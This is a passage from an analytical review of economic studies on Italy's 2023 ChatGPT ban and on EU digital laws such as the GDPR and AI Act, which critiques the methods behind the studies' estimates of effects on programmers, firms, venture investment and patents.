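While the ban was still in force, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian developers had fallen by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Their data covered more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. The 50% fall was in one kind of output, releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, 2.4% published a release on an average day, and the ban lowered that probability by 1.2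 percentage points for the Italians. There were about 4,600 such users in the three countries, so about 110 of them published a release each day, on average, and only some of those were Italian.

Kreitmeir and Raschky had chosen releases as their preferred measure, but their other measures did not show the same effect. The total number of actions on GitHub did not fall, and two broader measures of output fell by amounts that could easily be due to chance. Users without an affiliation showed no effect. Of the 16 estimates of the ban's effect in the main table, only the one for releases passes the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16.

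A year later, the same two economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed 36,358 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. They measured whether each user had produced any output on a given day, and compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April. They found no significant effect on output across all users. Experienced users, whose accounts dated from before 2017, closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), but their overall output did not clearly change. Users with newer accounts became around 10% more productive in the first two business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving inexperienced programmers faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming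 questions were wrong.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. The ban lowered output by 6.4%. Output fell 15% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among the rest.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
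|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Days or weeks compared | 2 days before, 2 days after | 4 days before, 4 days after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Outcome | Any release that day | Any output that day | Weekly count of new projects, saved changes and proposed changes |
| Effect on all users | Not estimated | No significant change | −6.4% |
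| Who changed most | Users with an affiliation, −50% | Newer half of accounts, about +8% | Newest quarter of accounts, −15% |

### Why the answers differ

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing, arguing that software projects take weeks, so four days are too few to show the effect of losing ChatGPT. This is a reasonable objection to the 2024 design, but their own week-by-week estimates suggest that it isn't the explanation. They found that Italian output in the first week of the ban was 7.9% lower relative to the week before. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared almost the same two weeks and found no overall fall.

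Part of the difference may come from what each team measured. Suppose a developer saves 20 changes a day in the last week of March and 10 a day in the first week of April. A count would show output falling by half, but a measure of whether there was any output each day would show no change. Very active users therefore have much more influence on the results of Bonabi and colleagues, whose Italian users averaged about 5 saved changes a week with a standard deviation of nearly 17. When Kreitmeir and Raschky used counts as a check, they took logarithms, which reduces the influence of the most active users, and again found no fall.

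The conclusion also depends on how researchers interpret a count of activity. In a master's thesis on the ban, Wiedmann found that affiliated users' actions on GitHub rose by about 12% and interpreted this as a loss of efficiency, reasoning that people without ChatGPT needed more steps to do the same work. Kreitmeir and Raschky, by contrast, interpret a rise in output as a gain.

Easter, which fell on 9 April, also complicates the comparison, because the four days after the ban led up to the holiday weekend and people in different countries take different days off around it. Thursday 6 April, the last day in the 2024 comparison, was a public holiday in most of Spain but an ordinary working day in Italy, which would make Italians look busier. Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they left out each comparison country in turn, so Spain alone does not explain their finding.

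They also ran a placebo test on the week before Easter 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist, and describe the results as reassuring because none of the estimates for output was significant. But for users with newer accounts, the probability of producing something on a given day rose by 1.6 percentage points in the placebo, nearly as much as the 1.9 points in 2023. The placebo estimate is not significant mainly because it is based on far fewer users, about 7,300 newer accounts against 18,710 in 2023. If Italians with newer accounts tend to work a little more than their neighbours before Easter, the ban explains almost none of the 2023 rise.

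One of their results for newer accounts is stronger. The measure of how often project owners accepted users' proposed changes rose by 1.2 points from a base of 2.6%, and the rise remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. But in another placebo test, for the week before the ban, the same measure had fallen by 0.6 points. That week is the baseline for the main estimate, so some of the rise may be a recovery from that drop.

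Their estimates also depend on whether Italy and the comparison countries are allowed to follow different linear trends over the eight days, as they are in the main version. Without this adjustment, the ban appears to have raised the output of *all* users by about 5%, a highly statistically significant result. Kreitmeir and Raschky call their estimates stable across these versions, which is true for newer accounts but not for users as a whole.

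The study by Bonabi and colleagues has more data from before the ban, but its 6.4% figure also depends on the baseline. The table shows Italian output relative to the comparison countries, with the last week before the ban set to 100.

| Period | Italian output relative to the comparison countries |
|---|---|
| Weeks 8 to 5 before the ban | 104.2 |
| Weeks 4 to 1 before the ban | 99.3 |
| Four weeks of the ban | 95.3 |
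| Four weeks after the ban | 100.8 |

These figures are averages of the weekly estimates. The 6.4% is the gap between the ban weeks and all eight weeks before. The fall is about 4% against the last four of those weeks and nearly 9% against the first four. Italian output had already slipped by about 5% between the first and second halves of the eight weeks, and at that pace it would have reached about 95 in April without any ban. No single week before the ban differed significantly from the last one, which Bonabi and colleagues take as support for parallel trends, but as Roth and colleagues warned, such tests often miss real differences.

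The rise in output after 28 April supports the ban as the explanation, because a steady decline would have continued. During the ban, however, output was significantly lower only in the first and fourth weeks. The fourth week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. It fell on a Tuesday, so some people will have taken the Monday off too. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of official working days, but this does not account for extra days that people chose to take off.

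### Workarounds and other tools

Italians could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google searches for VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than expected on an index that runs to 100. Use of Tor bridges, another way of hiding one's location, was about 9% higher over the week. Workarounds shrink the estimated effect of the ban because they let some Italians keep using ChatGPT, but they would not turn a fall into a rise.

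Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the effect of VPN use by looking only at the first week, when they thought few people would have had time to set one up, and got similar estimates. But the search data suggest that people looked for VPNs most during that week. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the brief fall in releases to the time people spent on workarounds. If so, the fall would measure the disruption caused by the ban and would be weak evidence about the value of ChatGPT.

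Researchers disagree about which other tools were available during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) write that Italians could still use Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues write that Bard reached Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard. They all agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that completes code as a programmer types, kept working. To see whether Italians had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. Some people switching to Copilot could explain the smaller fall in the first group, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

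### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how investors reacted to the ban. They matched 228 Italian listed companies with 228 similar ones in other EU countries and the UK. They defined a company as exposed if it belonged to an industry, such as information or professional services, where ChatGPT could do or help with many of the tasks. During the ban, the shares of exposed Italian firms lagged by about 9%.

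The 9% estimate is the sum of two gaps. Exposed Italian firms did about 4 percentage points worse than other Italian firms, while exposed firms elsewhere did 4.7 points better than other firms there. More than half of the estimate therefore depends on the assumption that exposed Italian firms would have made the same relative gains as exposed firms abroad. The regression also gives large companies more weight, so bad news about one big telecoms or media group could change the estimate considerably.

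The 9% gap seems too large to reflect only lost work. For a firm worth 15 times its annual profit, losing even a whole month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. Investors must have feared much longer restrictions, or something else must have been depressing those shares. Bertomeu and colleagues favour the first explanation, and point out that the shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back. Lasting worry about regulation would produce that pattern, but so would a cause unrelated to ChatGPT. They ran a placebo test on one other date, in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt, and found no similar gap. Repeating the calculation for every month of the previous few years would be more informative, because it would show how often exposed Italian firms lagged by 9% without a ban.

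Washington University in St. Louis publicised the study under a headline saying that the ban had hurt Italy's businesses and economy. The university's article, *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), said the ban might be the strongest evidence yet of the technology's "transformative impact on business and the economy". But Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the Italian stock market as a whole. They write that their results do not measure the damage to the Italian economy, and that share prices leave out the value of privacy.

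The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), instead compares financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who cover the same Italian company. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. This is a better comparison than the one between companies, because any news about a company reaches both groups of analysts. It does not remove things that affected only people working in Italy, such as the holiday on 25 April, but a holiday would not explain why the effect was larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text. The sample is small, with 177 analysts in the 2023 version, about a third of them in Italy.

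### One treated country

All of these studies cover many people or firms but only one treated country. The three GitHub papers calculate their margins of error by clustering at the user level, which accounts for similarities in one person's output from day to day but treats different users as independent. They aren't independent when a national holiday, strike or heatwave affects thousands of Italian users at once, because their records then reflect the same event.

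The uncertainty in such an estimate has roughly two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{country}}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{user}}}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{country}}$ is how much a country's output typically drifts from the others' for country-specific reasons, $C$ is the number of comparison countries, $\sigma_{\text{user}}$ is the variation between individual users, and $n$ is the number of users. Adding users shrinks only the second part.

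Bonabi and colleagues report a 6.4% fall with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the fall is about three standard errors and clearly significant. Suppose national output also drifts by 3% for unrelated reasons. With two comparison countries, the first part of the formula contributes 3 × √1.5, or about 3.7 points, and would contribute the same amount with ten times as many users. Combined with the 2.1, it gives a standard error of 4.2, so the fall is only one and a half standard errors and no longer significant. The 3% is invented, and nobody has measured the true drift for these weeks. If it were below 1%, the fall would still be significant.

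A placebo test across countries would help, but with only Italy, France and Portugal, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 3. With all 27 EU members, which all have GitHub users, it would be 1 in 27, or about 4%. Kreitmeir and Raschky came close to this in their 2024 paper's analysis of workarounds, which treated Italy as a single unit and compared it with other EU countries using a method related to synthetic control. The jump in VPN searches passed that stricter test and is probably the most reliable finding about the ban.

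*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (2025) also uses the same month, comparing hotel reviews in Italy with those in Germany and France. The more outcomes researchers study, the more likely they are to find a change that happened in Italy that April for other reasons and attribute it to the loss of ChatGPT.

A study of the job site LinkedIn has the same weakness. LinkedIn began using its members' data to train generative AI in August 2024, stopped doing so for members in Hong Kong that October after the privacy commissioner there raised concerns, and resumed in November 2025. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares firms in Hong Kong with firms in Singapore, where LinkedIn kept using the data. Staff turnover in Hong Kong rose by about 15% relative to Singapore, and vacancies stayed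 open longer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is in effect a comparison between two markets, and that their standard errors may understate the uncertainty.

Their check on this shows how much one comparison country can matter. When they added South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, the estimated effect on turnover fell from 0.0020 to 0.0002, or from 15% to 1.5%. They describe the results as similar because the estimate was still significant, but the much smaller effect is a different finding, and most of the original gap may have come from something that happened in Singapore. However, the fall in how long people stayed in their jobs became larger with the extra countries, and the share of vacancies that led to a hire rose again when LinkedIn resumed using the data.

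### A sudden order and a lasting rule

Even a perfect estimate of the ban's effect would measure only the effect of losing ordinary access to ChatGPT for four weeks in April 2023, on people who could use a VPN and mostly expected to get the service back. A standing regime differs in some ways that would make its effect larger and others that would make it smaller.

People had no time to prepare for the ban. A programmer who had relied on ChatGPT for four months lost it overnight, in the middle of a project. Under a lasting ban, the same programmer would find another tool or learn to work without one, so a sudden ban can look more harmful than a permanent one. A short ban can also look less harmful, because people can put off some tasks for a month but not for years, and a firm that expects a tool to return has no reason to move staff abroad or cancel an investment. Bertomeu and colleagues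 note that if investors expected the ban to be short, the fall in share prices would understate the cost of a long one.

The ban also cannot be used to estimate the effect of having strict rules on paper, because France, Spain, Austria and Portugal had the same privacy law as Italy. The difference in April 2023 was that one regulator enforced it against one company. The comparison countries were somewhat affected too. The French, Spanish and German authorities announced investigations during April, so investors may have begun to expect bans there. To check this, Bertomeu and colleagues used only British firms for comparison, and the result for share prices held.

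None of the studies measures what the order achieved. OpenAI introduced the age checks and the new right to object before the service reopened, and the Garante announced that the changes gave more rights to users and non-users across Europe. A comparison between Italy and France would therefore miss much of the benefit, because the French received it too, even though only Italy lost ChatGPT for a month.

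The product has also changed. In April 2023 Copilot could only complete code, and its conversational version came out that December. The estimates describe what programmers lost when one early chatbot became unavailable and they had few alternatives. They give little idea of what programmers would lose under a similar rule now that there are several chatbots, or under a rule that applied to all of them.

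## European and American innovation after the EU's digital laws

The Italian ban came without warning and ended after four weeks, whereas most of the debate about Europe and America concerns lasting laws that companies know about years in advance. Economists have looked for the effects of those laws mainly in venture capital deals and patent applications, and have reached opposite conclusions.

Critics of the laws often cite Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who wrote *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) at the request of the Commission's president. *Draghi on Europe*, by the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, reproduces some of its main passages on technology. Draghi writes that the EU's stance towards tech companies "hampers innovation", and counts around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also says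 that complex national procedures discourage inventors from filing for patents, which makes it harder for young companies to sell across the whole EU.

Draghi doesn't blame regulation alone. He notes that the EU has only three of the world's top 50 research institutions by publications in leading science journals, while the US has 21 and China 15. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), he also wants better connectivity and computing infrastructure. He dates Europe's worries about slow growth to the start of the century, long before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018.

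In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024) argues that the critics have the wrong cause, and that American tech companies owe their success to features of the American system that the EU has not managed to copy. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* sets out some of the mechanisms she proposes. European start-ups depend on bank loans, and banks avoid risk more than venture capitalists do. Bankruptcy laws that favour creditors make failure expensive, so fewer people try. The same EU law can also work differently in each member state, which makes it costly to expand across borders.

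A third position is that the effect depends on the rule. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, written for a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, Meyers and de Streel (2026) note that Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in mobile networks after the EU made a single standard, GSM, compulsory. They think the GDPR, by contrast, protected people's rights but failed to produce the European privacy-technology industry that lawmakers had hoped for.

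Most of the causes Bradford cites change slowly, so comparing *changes* around the date of a law could in principle separate their effects from the law's. But a law has several dates, and the comparison could be made around any of them.

### The date of a law

The Commission proposes an EU law, Parliament and the member states adopt it, it enters into force, and its duties begin to apply, often years later.

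| Stage | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 2012 | April 2021 |
| Adoption | April 2016 | 2024 |
| Entry into force | May 2016 | 1 August 2024 |
| Duties apply | 25 May 2018 | Bans: February 2025. General-purpose models: August 2025. High-risk systems: December 2027 and August 2028 |

The choice among these dates can change an estimate severalfold. Suppose the Commission proposes a law at the start of year 1, the EU adopts it at the start of year 4, and its duties apply from the start of year 6. Start-up funding, measured relative to a comparison country, stays at 100 through year 3. It drops to 96 for the two years after adoption, because investors expect the law to take effect, and to 90 once the duties apply. A researcher who dates the law to its proposal and has data up to year 5 averages three years at 100 and two at 96, and finds a fall of 1.6 points. Another who dates it to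 its application and uses years 4 and 5 as the baseline finds a fall of 6. The full effect is 10. Measuring it requires data from before anyone reacted and from after the duties applied, but a longer gap between the two leaves more time for something else to affect funding in one place more than the other.

Anticipation can also have the opposite sign, if firms hurry to launch a product or raise money before a rule applies.

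Much of the AI Act's effect cannot be in the data yet. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a comparison of AI rules in four jurisdictions, gave August 2027 as the date of full enforcement. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment took effect six days before the duties for high-risk systems would have applied (*Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, Washington Examiner).

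### Venture deals after the GDPR

The GDPR limits what organisations may do with personal data. The best-known study of its effect on investment is *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. It applies difference-in-differences to venture deals, in which investors buy stakes in young companies, from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ventures, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Deals in ventures that relied more on data fell by about 31%. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

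The larger fall among data-related ventures and the timing of the effects both suggest that the GDPR was responsible. The effects were much smaller between the law's adoption in 2016 and its application in 2018, and the fall for data-related ventures began only after the law applied. However, consumer-facing ventures were already losing deals in 2016, so the months before May 2018 are not a reliable baseline for them.

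The data end 11 months after the GDPR began to apply, and the effect was larger in the first six of those months than in the rest. The difference could be due to the difficulty of adjusting to a new law while nobody was sure what counted as compliance. The study cannot show whether the GDPR still reduces the money European start-ups raise.

The 26.1% is also a fall relative to America. If European deals had stayed at 100 a month while American deals rose from 100 to 135, the relative fall would be 26% even though Europe had lost no deals. Accounts of the study tend to drop this distinction. In *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, cited an early version of the study and announced that investment in EU technology firms had dropped by over half since the GDPR, without mentioning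 the comparison with America. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) included the comparison but presented the fall in the number of deals as a fall in investment.

The amount invested and the number of deals can change differently. Bertamini and colleagues found that IT infrastructure received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but 28% when they counted only the EU's 27 members. Most of the difference came from a single investor country. Deal counts are less sensitive to a few giant investments, so they are the better outcome for comparing jurisdictions, but they give a €500,000 deal the same weight as a €500 million deal.

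A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), narrowed the finding by separating deals according to where the lead investor was based. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to American ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 13.0%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more European deals as junior partners alongside a local lead, which made up for some of the loss.

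A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that American investors made around 200 deals a month in American ventures in 2014 and about 350 after the GDPR, while their monthly deals in European ventures fell from around 80 to about 50. In proportional terms, slightly more than half of the widening gap came from the growth in American deals. Attributing the whole widening to the GDPR assumes that European ventures would otherwise have shared in that growth. European investors made fewer deals in both American and European ventures, which suggests that something besides European privacy law was affecting them.

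In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) changed the design to a triple difference, which deals with part of this problem:

$$\hat\tau = (\Delta_{\text{EU, exposed}} - \Delta_{\text{US, exposed}}) - (\Delta_{\text{EU, less exposed}} - \Delta_{\text{US, less exposed}})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the number of financing rounds after the GDPR, and "exposed" industries are those that depend more on data. Suppose rounds in exposed industries fall by 10% in Europe and rise by 15% in America, a gap of −25 percentage points. In less exposed industries they fall by 2% and rise by 4%, a gap of −6. A privacy law can't explain much of the second gap, so the researcher subtracts it and attributes the remaining −19 points to the GDPR. The subtraction also removes the effect of anything that hit all European ventures equally, such as a weak economy.

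With this design, Jin and colleagues estimated that rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in exposed European industries. The estimate is more convincing than the original 26.1%, but it covers only one kind of financing. A boom confined to American data companies would still bias the estimate, because it would raise only $\Delta_{\text{US, exposed}}$.

Ion (2025), in *AI in Business*, reports that Frey and Presidente found that firms subject to the GDPR lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales on average, with the losses concentrated among small and medium-sized firms. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a Lund University thesis (Rydfors, 2025), compared AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those in Canada and Israel and found no significant effect, but with five countries it could have detected only a very large one.

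The GDPR probably deterred some American investors in its first year, mostly from backing young companies that depend on data. The evidence for a lasting fall in European innovation is much weaker.

### Patents before and after three packages

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper published by the London School of Economics in July 2026, concludes that it does not. Tomić and Dragičević examined the GDPR, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme, announced in December 2019) and the AI Act, using a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They matched each package with a technology, such as computer security and cryptography for privacy and a set of machine-learning categories for AI.

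They then compared the average number of applications before and after each package. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last two show how far EU applications ended above or below the level they would have reached at the comparator's growth rate. For AI against the US, for instance, the ratio is 197.9 / 178.6, so EU applications ended 11% above that level.

| Technology (package) | EU growth | US growth | Rest of world growth | EU against US rate | EU against rest-of-world rate |
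|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (GDPR) | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% | −17% | −13% |
| Climate technology (Green Deal) | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% | +16% | −4% |
| Batteries (Green Deal) | 55.2% | 40.1% | 124.9% | +11% | −31% |
| Core AI (AI Act) | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% | +11% | −2% |

Tomić and Dragičević emphasise that the EU outgrew the United States in climate technology and AI. They also write that the EU did not lag "the United States or other comparators" after adoption, but it grew more slowly than the rest of the world in all four rows of the table. A critic of EU rules could use the same figures to report that innovation had suffered every time. The sign of the apparent effect depends on the comparator, and the table does not show whether Europe without the AI Act would have grown like the United States or like the rest of the world.

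The AI Act binds any company whose systems reach people in the EU, so America is not an untreated comparison for it either. Nagrath (2026) makes this point in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, which argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's compliance costs.

The dates are a bigger problem. Tomić and Dragičević date the AI Act to its proposal in April 2021. Their "before" period is 2016 to 2020, and their "after" period is 2021 alone, although elsewhere they count AI patents up to 2022. There was no proposal until April, and for the rest of the year there was only a draft, without the duties on general-purpose models that lawmakers added later. Many of the inventions in that year's applications must have been under way before the draft appeared. The 97.9% therefore shows that AI was booming in Europe before the AI Act could have done much. Similarly,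 the "after" period for the Green Deal starts in January 2019, 11 months before its announcement.

Their most repeated finding is that EU applications did not fall in absolute terms after any of the packages. In a field growing this fast, that is a very weak test of the laws' effects. If European AI applications would otherwise have grown by 102.3%, as they did in the rest of the world, the law would have had to eliminate more than half of them to produce a decline. For privacy technology, it would have had to eliminate about 29%. Few critics of the EU claim an effect that large.

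Patent applications in machine learning or cryptography also only indirectly measure Draghi's complaint, which is largely that young companies can't grow. A start-up that drops a product because of legal costs may never have planned to patent anything. And the GDPR could increase patents in computer security, because companies need better security to comply, while reducing the number of new businesses that use personal data.

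### A filter that reverses the result

In Tomić and Dragičević's simple count, the GDPR is the only case where the EU fell behind the US. They suspected that low-quality applications were distorting the count, so they repeated the comparison with a subset they call high quality, and the result reversed. Privacy applications in the subset grew by 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the US, which puts the EU 19% above the American rate instead of 17% below it. They conclude that the law displaced weak applications and left the substantial ones.

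A patent passes Tomić and Dragičević's filter if its applicants come from more than one country, or its inventors from at least three. They treat this as a stand-in for patents filed in Europe, America and Japan, a common sign of value. But the filter measures cooperation across borders, so a joint application from a French and a German company passes, while one from a Californian and a Texan company fails. EU research programmes fund consortia drawn from several member states, so growth in such funding would raise the European figure regardless of the inventions' quality. The filter also does not remove "domestic-only" American filings, as they suggest it does, because the data contain only applications to the European Patent Office, which are already foreign filings for an American company.

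The filter also lowered American growth only slightly, from 47.4% to 44.2%. If junk patents had inflated that growth, it should have dropped much more. The reversal comes almost entirely from Europe, where patents with international teams grew three times as fast as patents overall. This could be the improvement in quality that Tomić and Dragičević describe. But Meyers and de Streel cite a study by Blind, Niebel and Rammer, who found that firms shifted from radical to incremental innovation under the GDPR.

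For AI, they say that the filter strengthened the EU's lead over the US. The lead grew from 19.3 to 21.8 percentage points but stayed at 11% in proportional terms. They did not publish filtered growth for the rest of the world, which grew faster than the EU in the unfiltered data.

They also use patent records to test whether Europe is losing its AI researchers to America. Each year from 2018 to 2022, European applicants filed more AI patents with American-based inventors than American applicants filed with European-based inventors, which they interpret as a net flow of talent to the EU. But the records give the inventor's home address at the time. An engineer who works in a German company's Californian laboratory therefore counts as talent flowing to Europe. A French researcher who moves to California to work for Google counts as an American inventor with an American employer, so the test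 misses the people the brain-drain argument is about. Even on this measure, the net flow fell by more than half over the period, from 47.4 patents a year to 21.7.

### Synthetic Europe

Tomić and Dragičević next built a synthetic EU from 11 donor countries, with each technology's share of patents as the outcome, and ran a placebo test on each donor.

| Package | Synthetic EU | Fit before | Estimated effect (points) | Placebo rank | One-sided p-value |
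|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 70% US, 30% Japan | Good | −4.6 | 3 of 12 | 0.25 |
| Green Deal | 100% US | Poor | +12.4 | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| AI Act | 50% US, 22% UK, 19% South Korea, 10% Switzerland | Good | +3.8 | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |

With 12 units, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 12, or 8.3%, so the test could not have found significant harm at the usual 5% level. The ranks appear to start from the most negative gap, as they should in a one-sided test for harm. If the ranking starts from the most positive gap instead, the estimated gains are not significant either, with p-values of 0.5 for the AI Act and 0.33 for the Green Deal.

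Two of the donors, the UK and Norway, were also subject to the GDPR's rules. The UK was still an EU member when the GDPR began to apply and kept its rules after leaving, and Norway adopted them in July 2018 as part of the European Economic Area. Neither has any weight in the synthetic EU for the GDPR, so the −4.6 estimate is unaffected. But both are among the 11 placebos, and without them there would be 10 units, including the EU, and a minimum p-value of 10%.

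Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge much of this. They set aside the Green Deal estimate because nothing in the donor pool resembled the EU's strength in climate technology, and they say one year of data is too little to support strong claims about the AI Act. They treat synthetic control as one strand of evidence consistent with the others. For the GDPR, though, the synthetic control estimate and the unfiltered patent count are both negative.

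### What explains the research gap

The figure most likely to travel from this paper is its estimate that regulation explains about 2% of the gap between European and American spending on research and development (R&D). It comes from a decomposition, a method that splits a difference between two groups into parts. Tomić and Dragičević ran a regression on 33 countries over 19 years to estimate how strongly R&D spending, as a percentage of GDP, goes with each of six factors. A decomposition then takes the form:

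$$Y_{US} - Y_{EU} = \sum_k \beta_k\,(X_{k,US} - X_{k,EU}) + u$$

$Y$ is R&D spending, $X_k$ is the level of factor $k$, $\beta_k$ is that factor's regression coefficient, and $u$ is the part the factors don't explain. Each factor's share of the gap is its term in the sum divided by the total gap.

| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Capital-market fragmentation | 51% |
| Industry composition | 48% |
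| Public R&D spending | 34% |
| Venture-capital depth | 12% |
| Market-size integration | 8% |
| Regulatory stringency | 1.7% (interval −4.0% to 9.7%) |

The shares add up to 155%, but the formula requires the parts and the unexplained remainder to total 100%. Either the remainder is −55%, or the factors overlap and the method counts some of the gap more than once. Tomić and Dragičević attribute the excess to covariances between the factors. Either way, it would be a misreading to say that half of the gap is due to capital markets.

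Public R&D spending is also part of the total R&D spending it is supposed to explain. Countries whose governments spend more on research have higher totals partly by definition, so the 34% is not good evidence about what makes an economy innovative.

The regulation figure is based on the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers matters such as state ownership, licences for starting a business, and restrictions on professions and utilities. The index does not cover data protection or AI rules, so the 1.7% does not reflect the GDPR or the AI Act. The estimated coefficient is also slightly positive, meaning that stricter regulation goes with slightly more R&D. In a standard decomposition, regulation could therefore account for any of America's lead only if the index rated the United States as stricter, which is not the problem Draghi complained about.

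Venture capital raises the same difficulty as employers' encouragement did in the survey by Bick and colleagues. If the GDPR drove away American investors, as Jin and colleagues found, then part of its effect came from reducing venture capital, and the decomposition attributes that part to venture-capital depth instead of to the GDPR.

Tomić and Dragičević's figures on R&D over time also fit their account less well than they suggest. They write that the gap widened gradually from 0.82 percentage points of GDP in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, without accelerating when any package arrived. These are the averages they give for the periods around each package:

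| Period | EU R&D (% of GDP) | US R&D (% of GDP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–17 | 1.98 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| 2016–18 | 2.02 | 2.87 | 0.85 |
| 2018–20 | 2.13 | 3.21 | 1.08 |
| 2020–22 | 2.21 | 3.49 | 1.28 |
| 2021–23 | 2.22 | 3.55 | 1.33 |

The gap between European and American spending was no larger in 2015–17 than in 2005. Nearly all of the widening came afterwards, and it sped up at about the time the GDPR took effect. This is still poor evidence that the GDPR widened the gap, because European spending kept rising and the change came mostly from a surge in American spending, which a European privacy law is unlikely to have caused. But the data do not show a slow, steady structural drift.

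Their best evidence on this point covers only digital services, the sector most exposed to the GDPR. European business R&D in that sector stayed between 15% and 18% of the American level from 2010 to 2022, with no visible break in 2018, when the GDPR took effect. This is evidence against a collapse, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since a move from 18% to 15% would be a relative fall of a sixth.

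### Rules that arrive with subsidies

Tomić and Dragičević argue that regulation raises innovation when governments combine it with industrial policy, meaning subsidies and other support for chosen industries. They do not claim that regulation alone does so. The EU announced a €1 trillion investment plan alongside the Green Deal. For AI, Tomić and Dragičević list research programmes and the €43 billion Chips Act. The GDPR had no comparable funding.

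Tomić and Dragičević's data cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act, because the EU's regulation and industrial spending rose together, with a correlation above 0.95. When they put both into one regression, the estimates became unstable. A law that cut AI patents by 10%, combined with subsidies that raised them by 23%, would produce the same 11% lead over the American growth rate as a law with no effect and subsidies that raised patents by 11%. Repealing the law would increase patents only in the first case. For AI in 2021, even the combined effect of regulation and subsidies is doubtful, because the Chips Act dates from September 2023.

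They also tested whether patents respond to the build-up of EU policy rather than to a single date. They counted official documents on each technology, such as strategies and white papers, and found that the count predicted AI patents far better than the date of the Act. They infer that firms were reacting to a signal of commitment. Taken literally, their coefficient of 0.422 on the logarithm of patents means that each additional document is associated with about 50% more AI patents. The more likely explanation is reverse causation, in which the Commission wrote more about AI because AI was taking off.

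The GDPR is therefore the paper's only test of regulation without subsidies. Its estimated effect is negative with the unfiltered count and with synthetic control, but positive with the filtered count. The paper's robustness checks raise concerns about parallel trends for the GDPR and anticipation for the AI Act. In another check, the GDPR appeared to affect patents in climate technology, which it doesn't regulate. The results undermine the claim that European innovation collapsed under regulation, but they can't distinguish a moderate harm from a moderate benefit. The paper's statement that the three packages "fostered innovation growth" when combined with industrial policy goes well beyond this evidence.

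### Medical devices with duties due in 2028

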